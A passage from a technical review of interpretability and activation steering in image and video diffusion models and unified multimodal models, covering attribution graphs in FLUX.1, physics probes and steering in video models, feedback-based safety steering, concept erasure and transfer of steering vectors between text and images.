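| "White" | 2 | (0, −1) | −1.5 | −3 |

With a constant of −0.5, h = 6 + 1 − 3 − 0.5 = 3.5. This is positive, so the red feature is active despite the word "white". Doubling the "white" feature would lower h to 0.5, leaving red active. Removing the "stop sign" feature would lower h to −2.5 and switch red off. Both predictions assume that the attention weights stay the same, but a real intervention may change them.

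DifFRACT then traces the most influential sources back to their own sources, and repeats this for up to 1,000 backward passes. This takes about 40 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. The graph for an image feature has around 10,000 nodes because it lists each position separately. Merging the positions leaves about 900.

Pruning removes the least influential nodes. In the example, the absolute contributions of "stop sign", "traffic light" and "white" are 6, 1 and 3, so they have 60%, 10% and 30% of the influence. A feature that supplied half of the input to "stop sign" would have 30% of the influence through that path. DifFRACT keeps the smallest set of features that covers 80% of the influence within each stream (text or image), so here it would keep "stop sign" and "white" and drop "traffic light". The remaining contributions add up to 3 instead of 4, an error of 25%. In the real graphs,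 the average error after pruning was 12% for image targets and 9% for text targets. A typical image graph still had about 300 nodes and 16,000 connections, so people have to group related features by hand before they can interpret it.

The contributions add up in the altered model, but not necessarily in the original FLUX.1-schnell. To check the graphs against the original, the team removed single features from it and measured how much other features changed. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.69 in graphs for image features and 0.56 in graphs for text features. *Circuit Tracing* reported 0.72 on a related test in a language model. The FLUX test compares only the sizes of the changes, so it doesn't confirm that connections marked as negative are negative.

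### From text to image

For 20 image features, the team built one graph at each of schnell's four denoising steps, then repeated the analysis on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at similar noise levels. The table shows how much of the attribution came from the text stream.

| Noise level | FLUX.1-schnell | FLUX.1-dev | SD3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
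| About 0.75 | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 0.5 | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 0.25 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

If the graphs are right, changing text features late in generation should have little effect. The team suppressed the text features for "cat" on 12 prompts with three seeds each. Suppressing them in schnell's first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, while suppressing them in the last two steps removed it from none. *SHIFT* found the same pattern when removing Snoopy. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) used a different attribution method on SD3.5 Medium and also found that text tokens contributed less at later steps.

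The prompt's content can still matter as its share falls, because each graph starts from the noisy latent at its own step, so anything the prompt added to the picture earlier counts as coming from the image. Information can also move between the text and image streams within a step. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that the prompt's meaning enters the image tokens in the first block and then moves into the fixed template tokens that surround the prompt. Image tokens attend more to these template tokens than to the prompt's words.

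### Context features and suppressors

Mazur and colleagues steer by multiplying a feature's activation by a chosen factor. A factor of 0 removes the feature's contribution, but most of their experiments use factors between −10 and −80, which reverse the contribution and greatly enlarge it. The effects of such strong reversals are weak evidence that the model normally relies on the features, as with the strings-of-lights feature in SDXL Turbo.

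In the graph for "baseball bat", some source features are active on the words "baseball bat". Others, which the team calls context features, are active on related words such as "glove" and "batter". The usual method, which chooses features by their activation on the concept's own words, would miss the context features. The team suppressed five features of each kind with a factor of −15, on 16 prompts with three seeds each. People then judged the pictures without knowing which features the team had suppressed.

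| Features suppressed | Shape kept, but no longer a baseball bat | Object replaced or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 27.1% | 45.8% |
| Context | 87.5% | 6.3% |

Suppressing the context features typically turned the bat into a plain wooden stick. Suppressing both sets left a recognisable bat in only 2.1% of the pictures. The two sets clearly have different effects, but the size of the difference depends on the judge. A vision-language model classified many of the sticks as bats, and its figure for the context features was 37.5% instead of 87.5%.

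Graphs can also show which features suppress a concept. The graph for a cat image feature includes a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative connections. The team guessed that this text feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs, and tested the guess on 36 pictures per condition from prompts that asked for a dog.

| Intervention | Pictures with a cat |
|---|---|
| Dog features × −60 | 2.8% |
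| Suppressor × −60 | 0% |
| Dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | 36.1% |

Suppressing the dog features alone usually removed the dog without adding a cat. Intervening on the suppressor as well turned the dog into a cat in about a third of the pictures, which suggests the suppressor matters. But the dog features' factor also changed between the two tests, from −60 to −20. The experiment needed two more conditions, one with the dog features alone at −20 and one with an unrelated feature in place of the suppressor.

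Tracing a feature back to its source can also lead to a better feature to steer. In the graph for a reflection feature in block 12, a similar feature in block 11 contributed about ten times as much as any other source. The team suppressed each of these two features in 85 pictures. Among the pictures where the reflection faded or disappeared, the reflecting surface stayed intact in 38 of 44 for the block 11 feature and 18 of 48 for the block 12 feature. As a negative control, the team suppressed two block 11 features that contributed about 1% as much as the main source, and none of the 85 pictures changed.

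### Fixing a colour at a fixed budget

The graph for the red feature suggests why the stop sign came out red. Text features for objects that are usually red activate the red feature, while features for the requested colour inhibit it, and the activation is often stronger. Suppressing the red feature together with three of these object-related features produced the requested colour in 26 to 30 of 30 pictures for each of three prompts: a white stop sign, a black ladybug and a blue pomegranate.

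Suppressing four features might work better than suppressing the red feature alone, regardless of how the other three are chosen. The team therefore compared several ways of choosing those three, using eight prompts with 30 seeds each and a factor of −80 throughout. One method, co-activation, selects the text features most often active alongside the red feature across 48 prompts.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
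|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Plus three by contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Plus three by co-activation | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The graph's lead over co-activation in producing the requested colour is not statistically significant. Its main advantage is that its features destroy fewer objects, but this result is fragile. One person labelled all the pictures, and when a vision-language model judged them instead, the gap shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5 and was no longer significant. The outcome also varies greatly between prompts. The graph's features destroyed the object in all 30 pictures of a blue strawberry, which account for 30 of their 33 failures. A strawberry may be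 hard to recognise without the features associated with red.

The comparison is slightly biased towards the graph, because the team had already seen its three companions succeed on three of the eight prompts. Results from other models are more encouraging. The team chose new features for each model and, using the vision-language model as the judge, looked only at pictures that were red without steering. On FLUX.1-dev, graph-chosen features gave the requested colour in 81.9% of cases and destroyed 7.2% of the objects, compared with 62.7% and 31.3% for features chosen by co-activation. On SD3.5 Medium, the graph was again better on both measures, but its features still destroyed a third of the objects.

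### When the text features are right and the picture is wrong

For the prompt "a room without a cat", FLUX.1-schnell usually draws a cat. The text stream contains features for emptiness that are active on the word "without", but amplifying them 30 times hardly helped. The cat was absent from 12.5% of the pictures, compared with 8.75% without the intervention. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. The team concludes that the information about emptiness doesn't reach the image stream. It's also possible that the emptiness features respond to words like "without" but have little to do with how the model uses those words.

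The results for number features are less clear-cut. On prompts that asked for five objects, the pictures contained 5.3 on average without amplification. Amplifying the features for "three", "four", "five" and "seven" gave averages of 4.3, 5.5, 6.4 and 8.1. The averages rose in the right order, but amplifying "five" moved the count further from five.

### What the graphs leave out

In the pruned graphs for image features, earlier features account for 46% of the quantity the graph is meant to explain. Another 30% comes from error terms, which combine the transcoders' errors with the features beyond DifFRACT's tracing limit. The text vectors and the noisy latent account for 12%, and thresholds and pruning remove the rest. An explanation of an image feature could therefore be missing an important source. Graphs for text features are much more complete, with features accounting for 84%.

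The graphs also leave out the model's later blocks. They cover 16 of the 19 double-stream blocks and none of the 38 single-stream blocks, so they don't show what happens to an intervention's effect in the remaining blocks before it reaches the picture.

Freezing attention also means that the graph shows what information attention moves but not why a token attends where it does. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, studied that question in small models trained to draw two coloured shapes. In a model that gave each word a random text vector, one cross-attention head matched relation words to positions on the canvas. For "above", the match was strongest at the top, which marked where the first shape should go. Removing this head's attention to the relation words cut the share of correct layouts from 67% to 33%, while doing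 the same to other heads had almost no effect. With a T5 text encoder, the model instead read the relation and both shapes from a single text token, and adding one filler word to the prompt sharply reduced its accuracy. Models can thus learn different circuits for the same task, so a circuit found in one generator may not exist in another.

The case studies come from an exploratory search. Mazur and colleagues looked at roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs and followed up those that suggested a testable idea. They say they chose the cases before knowing whether the interventions would work, but we still can't tell from the successes how often a typical graph leads to a useful intervention.

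### Scoring components instead

A simpler approach is to score each part of the network by its effect on a concept, without tracing how the parts affect one another. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, do this for individual weights:

score of weight w = w·(∂J/∂w)

J measures how far the noise prediction for a concept, such as "church", is from the prediction for an empty prompt. The score for a weight w estimates how much J would fall if w were set to zero. If w is 0.2 and the derivative of J with respect to w is 3, the score is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so removing the weight should lower J by about 0.6.

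In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the team zeroed the roughly 0.1% of feed-forward weights with the highest scores for one of ten kinds of object. A classifier then recognised that object in 1.8% of pictures on average, down from 78.2%. Recognition of the other nine kinds fell from 78.2% to 71.2%. Some weights have negative scores and seem to suppress a concept, like the suppressor in FLUX.1. With scores based on five example photographs, removing such weights raised recognition of chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%.

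The team concludes that knowledge of a concept is localised in a small number of weights. The erasure results show that those weights matter for ordinary prompts, but not that the concept is stored only there, since attackers with access to the altered model could still find prompts that produced churches 40–48% of the time.

Yamamoto and colleagues score larger components, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers. They trained a language model to answer questions about SD3.5 Medium's activations, for example about the colour of a door, and used the gradients of its answers to score each of 1,375 components. To test the scores, they generated pairs of pictures from prompts such as "red door" and "blue door" and copied the outputs of the top-scoring components from one run to the other. Copying the top four changed the attribute in 56% of cases, compared with 7.5% for four random components.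 Copying the top 32 changed it in 86%, compared with 12.5% for 32 random ones.

Because the copied outputs come from real runs, they are less extreme than activations multiplied by −60. But feed-forward layers in the early blocks scored highly for every attribute, so copying their outputs may transfer much more than a door's colour. Component scores also take much less computation than graphs. Editing a concept with Nguyen and colleagues' method takes about a minute, but the method wouldn't show that the words "stop sign" turned the sign red.

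## Directions in video models: motion, physics and content

Steering is harder in video than in still images, partly because the activations are larger. For a 41-frame clip, the video model Wan 2.1 works on 11 latent frames of 30 × 52 tokens, each a vector of 5,120 numbers. Hong, Chan and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* that this makes 11 × 30 × 52 × 5,120 = 87,859,200 values at every layer. FLUX.1 has about 3.1 million for a 512 × 512 image.

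Some concepts also exist only across frames. A single frame can show that a ball is red, but not that it is rolling left or speeding up. Objects move between tokens, because each token covers a fixed part of the picture for a fixed stretch of time. If a vector is added only where the ball starts, it will soon apply to the floor instead of the ball.

### Reading physics from simulated clips

Kneifl and colleagues used a physics simulator to make 200 clips of each of three scenes: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying under gravity that varies between clips. Because the clips were simulated, they knew every speed and angle exactly. They added noise to each clip's latent, ran a video model on it once and recorded the activations. They used the versions of Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0 that continue a given first frame.

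Linear probes then predicted the physical quantities from activations averaged either over all tokens or only over a disc around the object, which contains 1–2% of the tokens. The table gives R² for new clips, first for the disc and then for all tokens, with equal amounts of signal and noise in the latent. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores about 0.

| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
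|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 / 0.78 | 0.98 / 0.74 | 0.91 / 0.64 |
| Rolling direction (one component) | 0.99 / 0.85 | 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.53 |
| Gravity | 0.92 / 0.13 | 0.90 / 0.23 | 0.61 / 0.17 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 / 0.61 | 0.92 / 0.65 | 0.83 / 0.71 |
| Total momentum in a collision | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.76 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.64 |

Gravity can barely be read from the average over all tokens but is easy to read from the tokens at the ball. Total momentum is the exception, which makes sense because it is a property of both balls together.

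The disc gives the probe some help because the team places it using the simulator's record of the ball's path, so the choice of tokens depends on which way the ball rolls. To measure this, the team moved a disc of the same size along the mirror image of the path, on the opposite side of the picture. Probes could still read some of the direction there, so the disc's movement explains part of the score. Probes did worse when the disc stayed at the mirror image of the starting point, and best when it followed the ball.

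The tokens at the ball also contain information from other frames. Probes predicted gravity with an R² of 0.41 to 0.81 from the activations of a single latent frame, but only 0.07 to 0.12 from the same frame of the clean latent. In the collision scene, probes on tokens from before the impact predicted the speed after it, with 80% of the usual score in Wan and about half in the other two models. The team calls this anticipation, but the model was not predicting an unseen future, because its input included a noisy version of the later frames and attention runs over the whole clip.

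Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the models construct physical information during denoising. When the noise was about 100 times as strong as the signal, probes on the latent performed at chance, while probes on the activations could already predict speed and direction. However, the activations are computed from the latent and the first frame, so they can't contain information about the clip that these inputs lack. The network must have combined many faint traces of the motion into a form that a linear probe can decode.

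*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* tests this argument on models that generate human movement as joint positions. It measures how much a layer's activations add to the model's own current estimate of the finished motion. The activations raised the score by at most 0.01 for balance and flight. For how fast a jumping body falls, they raised it by about 0.08 early in denoising in one of the models, but the gain faded later.

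The same paper applies a nonlinear transform to Wan's clean latent, taking the size of each number's change between neighbouring frames and discarding its sign. A linear readout of these sizes identified the impossible clip in a matched pair 78% of the time. An object that vanishes may raise the numbers in one clip and lower them in another, depending on its colour and background, so a probe that averages the signed changes would detect nothing.

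A direction is more useful if it works in new scenes. Kneifl and colleagues changed the floor, the camera angle or the number of balls, or replaced the ball with a soda can. The probes at the object did poorly when applied unchanged, with a median R² of 0.16. The team then refitted only a multiplier and an offset, using ten clips from the new scene. This raised the median to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only to 0.30 for Open-Sora. In Wan and CogVideoX, the direction therefore mostly carries over to a new scene, although the steering strength may need to change.

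### Making the ball roll the other way

To steer the model, the team trained a probe on the activations of all tokens without averaging them, so the resulting direction has a separate vector for each token. For an 81-frame clip in Wan, the direction contains about 168 million numbers.

They then rotated each token's activation h part of the way towards its own vector d:

h′ = [sin((1 − α)θ)·h + sin(αθ)·d] / sin θ

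where θ is the angle between h and d. If the two have the same length and are at right angles, α = 0.25 gives h′ = 0.92h + 0.38d. The team used strengths of 0.25 to 0.275 at one block per model, and only in the first 10 of 40 denoising steps.

They tested seeds for which the ball rolled left when the prompt did not specify a direction. For comparison, they ran the same seeds without steering but with a prompt specifying that the ball rolls right. A program tracked the ball in each video and classified its path.

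| | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls right after a rightward push | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Rolls right when the prompt asks for it | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Rolls right after a leftward push | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Still rolls left after a leftward push | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The leftward push is the negative control, and it never sent a ball right. The last row shows the damage a push of this size does. The balls were already rolling left, so nearly all of them should have continued that way, but in Open-Sora two-thirds no longer had a clear leftward path. The program may have lost track of the ball, or the ball may have drifted vertically or broken up.

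Two other controls would strengthen the evidence that the direction matters: random directions of the same size, and leftward pushes on balls that roll right. The advantage over prompting is clear for CogVideoX and Open-Sora. For Wan, the gap between 45% and 30% could be luck, since the team reports only 52 seeds. (Some of the percentages, such as 1.7%, don't correspond to a whole number of seeds out of 52.)

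The direction may also represent where the ball appears in particular frames rather than its motion. These probes use ridge regression, which gives weights that are a weighted sum of the training examples. With far more weights than clips, the result is roughly an activation pattern from clips with rightward motion minus one from clips with leftward motion. Since every token has its own vector, much of this pattern could represent "a ball on the right in the later frames". Adding it would turn the ball around by changing where the model draws it, even if the model represents the direction of motion in some other way. Testing the same vectors on balls that start in different places would help distinguish these explanations.

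### Why averaged directions decode but don't steer

The team also tried a shortcut, training the probe on averaged activations and adding the same vector at every token. These probes detected the direction of motion well, but steering with them didn't change it. Weak steering had no clear effect, and strong steering ruined the video before the ball turned around.

Suppose, for example, that a clip has 100 tokens, the ball occupies two of them, and "rolling right" means adding 10 to one number at those two tokens. The average over all tokens then rises by 0.2. A probe can detect this change if the background varies little between clips. But adding 0.2 at every token gives the ball's tokens only 2% of the change they need. Multiplying by 50 gives them the full 10, but also adds 10 at the other 98 tokens. The averaged direction, applied at every token, has only 2% of the original's squared length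 (100 × 0.2² = 4, compared with 2 × 10² = 200). Kneifl and colleagues measured about 3% for a real direction. When they raised the strength to compensate, the picture smeared or the whole scene slid sideways.

They also suspect massive activations, rare values far larger than the rest. A few of these could dominate an average over tokens. In *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) rescale such values to improve video quality rather than to add a concept.

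This is why the team steered only rolling direction. For speed and gravity, the accurate probes came from averaged activations, and probes on all the tokens need more clips than the team had. One compromise would be to steer only the tokens at the object. *TokenDial* (Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues, 2026), a method for gradually adjusting attributes of a video, does something similar, using a soft mask over space and time to select which tokens to change. For a rolling ball, however, the mask would have to follow an object whose path the model is still generating.

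### Readable blocks and sensitive blocks

The best block for reading a property may also be a poor choice for changing it. Esmati and colleagues compared blocks for both uses in smaller models. To get activations for their probes of physical plausibility, they ran the sampler backwards from each finished clip to noise. They also generated new videos while adding noise to one block's output. They scored each of these videos by running the sampler backwards again and applying the probes.

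| | Easiest block to read | Blocks where noise did the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Wan (1.3B) | 22 | Early, especially 3 to 5 |
| CogVideoX (2B) | 21 | The first few |
| LTX (2B) | 17 | Early and late |

The mismatch described for Wan also appears in the other two models. The team infers that the network establishes physical structure early and makes it easiest to read later. A simpler explanation is that noise in an early block has more later blocks to disrupt. Either way, the result is a good reason not to choose a steering block by probe accuracy alone. Kneifl and colleagues steered at block 3 of 42 in CogVideoX-1.5 but at block 21 of 40 in the larger Wan.

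Readability can also depend on how researchers obtain the activations. When Esmati and colleagues ran Wan's sampler backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, they could still reconstruct the videos with only mild loss, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. They take this as evidence that the signal belongs to the exact path the model follows from noise to video. Kneifl and colleagues added noise to finished clips instead of following that path, and still read speed and direction almost perfectly. So some physical quantities can be read without whatever the coarse steps destroy.

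### Steering models that draw nothing

Some evidence on physics directions comes from video encoders, which turn a clip into vectors but don't generate video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied two families of encoder, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE v2. In V-JEPA 2, probes for impossible events jumped from near chance to 85–95% accuracy about a third of the way through the network. The direction of motion became readable at the same depth, while speed was readable from the first layers.

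Many dimensions of the activations encode the direction of motion. The team trained a probe to predict motion direction, removed the activation direction it had found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes failed. This took 40 to 50 rounds at the depth where motion direction first appears. Moving the activations along one probe direction hardly changed the motion direction that probes decoded afterwards, which stayed more than 80° from the target. Moving them along all the probe directions brought the error below 0.5°.

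This is weaker evidence of precise control than it appears, because probes also measured the result. If researchers set every component that the probes read, the probe outputs will match the chosen direction, whatever the rest of the network does with it. The experiment shows that a single direction captures very little of how these encoders represent motion. That doesn't contradict the experiment in which the ball turned around, because Kneifl and colleagues used a different vector for each of thousands of tokens and only had to choose between left and right.

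Another experiment by Joseph and colleagues gives better evidence about cause. Around the depth where direction appears, some attention heads attend mainly to nearby patches and frames. When the team blocked this local attention, R² for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy on impossible events fell from 78.3% to 61.7%. Accuracy at recognising objects in still images hardly changed (33.7% to 33.1%). These encoders therefore depend on local attention more for motion than for object recognition.

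*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) makes a stronger claim from weaker evidence. Alam trained a probe for impossible events at layer 5 of a 12-layer VideoMAE model and added the probe's weights to every token. With a push of 5 in one direction, the probe classified every test clip as impossible, and with the opposite push it classified every clip as possible. This result follows by construction because the push was along the probe's own weights, as it was with the probes in the music generator.

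Alam also reports that the effect disappears when the vector is added at layers 6 to 11, and concludes that the representation of physics is localised at layer 5 and earlier. But the probe reads layer 5, which nothing added at a later layer can affect, so the effect would disappear for any concept. The probes were also about as accurate at the first layer (69.8%) as at layer 5 (70.1%), which suggests that they rely partly on simple visual cues. A better test would measure a later output that was not used to choose the vector.

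### Feedback instead of a fixed push

Hong and colleagues steer what appears in generated videos instead of how it moves. Steering with a fixed vector applies the same push whether the concept is already strong or absent, without accounting for how later layers will change that push. Their method, LA-LQR (latent activation linear-quadratic regulator), addresses both problems with a standard tool from control engineering.

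It treats generation as a system that changes over time:

x_{s+1} = f_s(x_s, u_s)

Here x_s is the activation at stage s, and u_s is the push the controller adds. Each stage is one transformer block at one denoising step, and the sampler's update links one denoising step to the next. The controller computes pushes to bring a concept to a chosen strength, called the setpoint, while keeping them small.

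One stage with a single number shows how this works. Suppose the concept is e away from its setpoint, and the next stage turns this error into a·e + b·u. The controller minimises

q(a·e + b·u)² + r·u²

where q is the price of missing the setpoint and r is the price of pushing. The best choice is u = −q·a·b·e / (q·b² + r). With a = 1, b = 2, q = 1 and r = 4, the push is −0.25e, which halves the error. If the network would halve the error without help (a = 0.5), the best push is only −0.125e. The full method works backwards from the last stage, so that each push takes account of everything that follows.

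To do this for the whole activation, the controller needs a matrix that describes how each value affects every value at the next stage. The activation has 87,859,200 values, so the matrix has about 7.7 × 10¹⁵ entries. At four bytes per entry, the matrix for a single stage takes up over 30 petabytes.

Hong and colleagues therefore compress the problem. They write 20 contrast pairs of prompts, record the differences in activations, and find the 64 directions that capture most of these differences. The controller describes each activation by 64 numbers, so the matrix shrinks to 64 × 64. The team computes the matrices on one representative run and reuses them for other prompts. The push is then

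u = (β* − v·z)·Kv

where z is the compressed activation, v is the concept's direction in the compressed space, β* is the setpoint, and K is a matrix that the team computes in advance. If the setpoint is 3, an activation with strength 1 gets a push in proportion to 2, and one that already has strength 3 gets none.

In the main experiments, the controller measures the video tokens but steers the text embeddings. At each stage, it adds the same vector to every text token. Steering the video tokens directly also worked, but caused visual artefacts more easily. In ordinary cross-attention, shifting the text this way amounts to adding one fixed vector at every image patch, which suits a concept that affects the whole scene, such as a colour or the presence of nudity. This is much like the uniform push that failed to turn Kneifl and colleagues' ball around, so success here is weak evidence of control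 over motion.

The team tested the method on four-step versions of Wan 2.1 and HunyuanVideo-1.5, using prompts meant to produce harmful videos. GPT-4o judged whether each video contained the unwanted content and also described the steered and unsteered videos. The similarity columns compare these descriptions. All numbers are averages over five categories.

| | Wan: unwanted content | Wan: similarity | Hunyuan: unwanted content | Hunyuan: similarity |
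|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 36.9% | – | 31.5% | – |
| LA-LQR | 14.6% | 0.613 | 12.2% | 0.645 |
| SAFREE (filters text vectors) | 26.1% | 0.671 | 28.6% | 0.711 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman's text directions | 31.9% | 0.785 | 32.6% | 0.725 |
| Editing the weights | 36.3% | 0.828 | 32.6% | 0.739 |

LA-LQR removed far more harmful content than the alternatives, except for terrorism on Hunyuan. On Wan, it reduced pornography from 50% of videos to 9.5% and gore from 42% to 14%. On Hunyuan, terrorism remained in 24% of videos with LA-LQR and 16% with weight editing, a difference of only two videos out of about 25.

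LA-LQR also changed the videos most. Some of that change is unavoidable, since removing gore from a gory scene must change its description. But some may come from unrelated differences within the contrast pairs. In one pair for animal abuse, the harmless prompt describes a sunny backyard with warm afternoon light, and the harmful one describes a dimly lit backyard with harsh shadows. The direction will therefore include lighting, just as a "smile" direction made from badly matched examples includes glasses.

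Consistency scores can hide a loss of motion, because a subject that barely moves is easy to keep consistent. For animal abuse on Hunyuan, a score for how consistent the main subject looks from frame to frame rose from 0.951 to 0.975, while the share of videos with large movements fell from 96% to 59%. Other categories didn't show such a drop, so it isn't a general effect of the method.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, because none of the alternatives pushes the same text tokens with a fixed vector computed from the same pairs. The gains might come from better contrast pairs or a stronger push instead. The team also chose the settings separately for most categories on Wan.

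### Removing content from videos

*Pulling The REINS* (2026) uses a much simpler intervention for the same purpose. It labels examples as safe or unsafe and applies supervised principal component analysis, which finds the direction in the activations that depends most on the label. With a single yes-or-no label, the standard form of this analysis gives the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The paper reports that steering along this direction improved safety on two benchmarks in nine open-weight video models, across three architecture families, while preserving quality. It also reports that the steering remained effective against prompts written to get past filters.

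Unlike motion, violent or sexual content affects much of the clip and doesn't depend on following one object from token to token, which may explain why one direction could work so widely. This doesn't show that the models have a single concept of safety. A direction towards ordinary scenes with fully clothed people would also reduce most kinds of harmful content, and researchers couldn't distinguish the two by testing only harmful prompts.

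To remove a named concept, *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to video. An ordinary SAE encodes each token separately, ignoring its neighbours. *EraseSAE* uses convolutions to combine nearby positions within a frame. Its two parts are a context branch, which represents the scene, and a concept branch, which reserves a set of features for each concept to be removed.

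Training uses the model's attention to the concept's name to outline the object. The context branch has to reconstruct the activations outside the outline and output nothing inside it, where the two branches together have to match the original. An extra penalty discourages the concept's features from being active outside the outline. The method then compares prompts with and without the concept to pick the features that respond to it most specifically. During generation, these features show where the concept is at each denoising step, and the method suppresses it only there.

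The team reports that this beat the strongest alternative by 34.5% in erasure accuracy and by 8.3% in SSIM, a measure of how closely two pictures match in structure. The SSIM gain fits the design, since an edit that follows the object should leave the background alone. Training assigns the features to named concepts in advance and uses the outlines to set where they should be active, so the features don't show how the model itself organises concepts.

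The convolutions also work on one frame at a time, and the autoencoder links frames only through a penalty on sudden changes in the context branch. A single-frame SAE could still have a feature for falling or rolling, because the video model's own attention has already gathered information from the whole clip, as the gravity probes showed. One could suppress such a feature at the object's tokens and check whether the object stays while its motion changes, which would test this kind of local edit on the problem that averaged directions couldn't solve.

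## Directions shared between text and images

A unified multimodal model generates text and images with one set of weights, so a direction found in its text might also change its images. We can test this by adding a vector from text tokens to image tokens, or the reverse. Ekin and Gandelsman's text directions don't test this, because they are added to text vectors that the image generator already takes as input. If the transfer works, a researcher could find a direction in text, where contrast pairs are easy to write, and use it on images. It would also suggest that the model represents the word "happy" and a smiling face in partly the same way.

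### Why shared weights don't settle it

A model can process text and images with the same weights but use separate directions for each. Suppose each activation has two numbers, (a, b), and a layer turns them into (2a, 3b). If text depends only on the first number and images only on the second, adding (1, 0) to an image token doesn't change the image.

Training may push models towards this kind of separation. *Uni-X* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that text and images pull the shared weights in conflicting directions during training. The conflict was severe in the shallow and deep layers and weaker in the middle, where representations are more abstract, so its design uses separate layers for text and images at both ends of the network. *UniFork* (2025) also argues that a fully shared network forces a compromise between understanding images and generating them, but its design shares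 the early layers and separates the later ones. A model's architecture doesn't show how much its representations of text and images have in common.

### Moving a vector across

Zeng and colleagues tested this on three autoregressive models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. They used eight concepts: emotion (sad or happy), age, cleanness, chaos, size, depth (far or near), position (left or right) and colour (blue or red).

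For each concept, the team made 100 contrast pairs of sentences and 100 of pictures. The sentences in a pair differ in their last word, as in "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and the team recorded the activation at that word. For each picture pair, an image-editing model changed one original towards each extreme, and the team averaged the activations over all image tokens. They then took the mean difference at each layer and scaled it to length 1.

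They added the vectors at four consecutive layers (eight in Emu3.5), early, midway or late in the network. When steering pictures, they changed only the image tokens that the model was generating, which rules out the trivial explanation that a text-derived vector works by altering the prompt. When steering text, they asked the model to describe a day in the city and mention a given subject, so a mood or a colour could easily appear in the description.

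To measure the effect, Gemini 3.7 Flash compared each steered output with the unsteered one, without knowing which was which, and picked the one that showed more of, say, happiness. The concept rate is the share of 20 prompts for which it picked correctly, and a tie counts as a failure. The team plotted this rate against steering strength and took the area under the curve, scaled so that 1 would mean success on every prompt at every strength. Cross-modal recovery compares two such areas:

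recovery = (area for the transferred vector) / (area for the native vector)

A native vector is one that comes from the same kind of token it steers. Here is an invented case for "happy" in pictures:

| Share of the largest strength | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-derived vector (native) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Text-derived vector (transferred) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 |

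For the native vector, the average heights of the three segments are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, which gives an area of 0.53. For the transferred vector, they are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which gives an area of 0.40. Recovery is 0.40/0.53 = 0.75.

This measure slightly overstates how well vectors transfer from text to images, because each vector is tested over its own range of strengths, ending just after the outputs break down. The text-derived vectors pushed image tokens up to 1.5 times as far as the image-derived ones in UniAR, and about three times as far in Emu3.5 and Liquid. A recovery of 1 therefore means that the transferred vector does as well as the image-derived one when each is tested over its own range, but not necessarily at equal strength.

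For text, both vectors had the same range, but much of that range is useless. The concept rate peaked at 40% of the largest strength, where fluency had already dropped to about three quarters of normal, and beyond that the text became incoherent. The judge had instructions to ignore quality, so recovery on text partly compares one kind of broken text with another. Pictures degraded less, keeping about 90% of their coherence at 60% of the largest strength, where the concept rate had almost levelled off.

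### What transferred

The table gives recovery for UniAR's middle layers, then the average over all three models and all three layer ranges.

| Concept | UniAR: text to images | UniAR: images to text | All models: text to images | All models: images to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age | 1.29 | 0.74 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Cleanness | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
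| Chaos | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Depth | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Left or right | 0.07 | – | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Colour | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

In UniAR's middle layers, vectors found in text recovered 84% of the native vectors' effect on pictures, and vectors found in pictures recovered 74% of the native effect on text. The 84% average includes the left/right concept, which failed to transfer to pictures. The 74% average excludes it because even the native vector barely worked on text. Without left/right, the averages are 95% and 74%, a gap of 21 points instead of 10.

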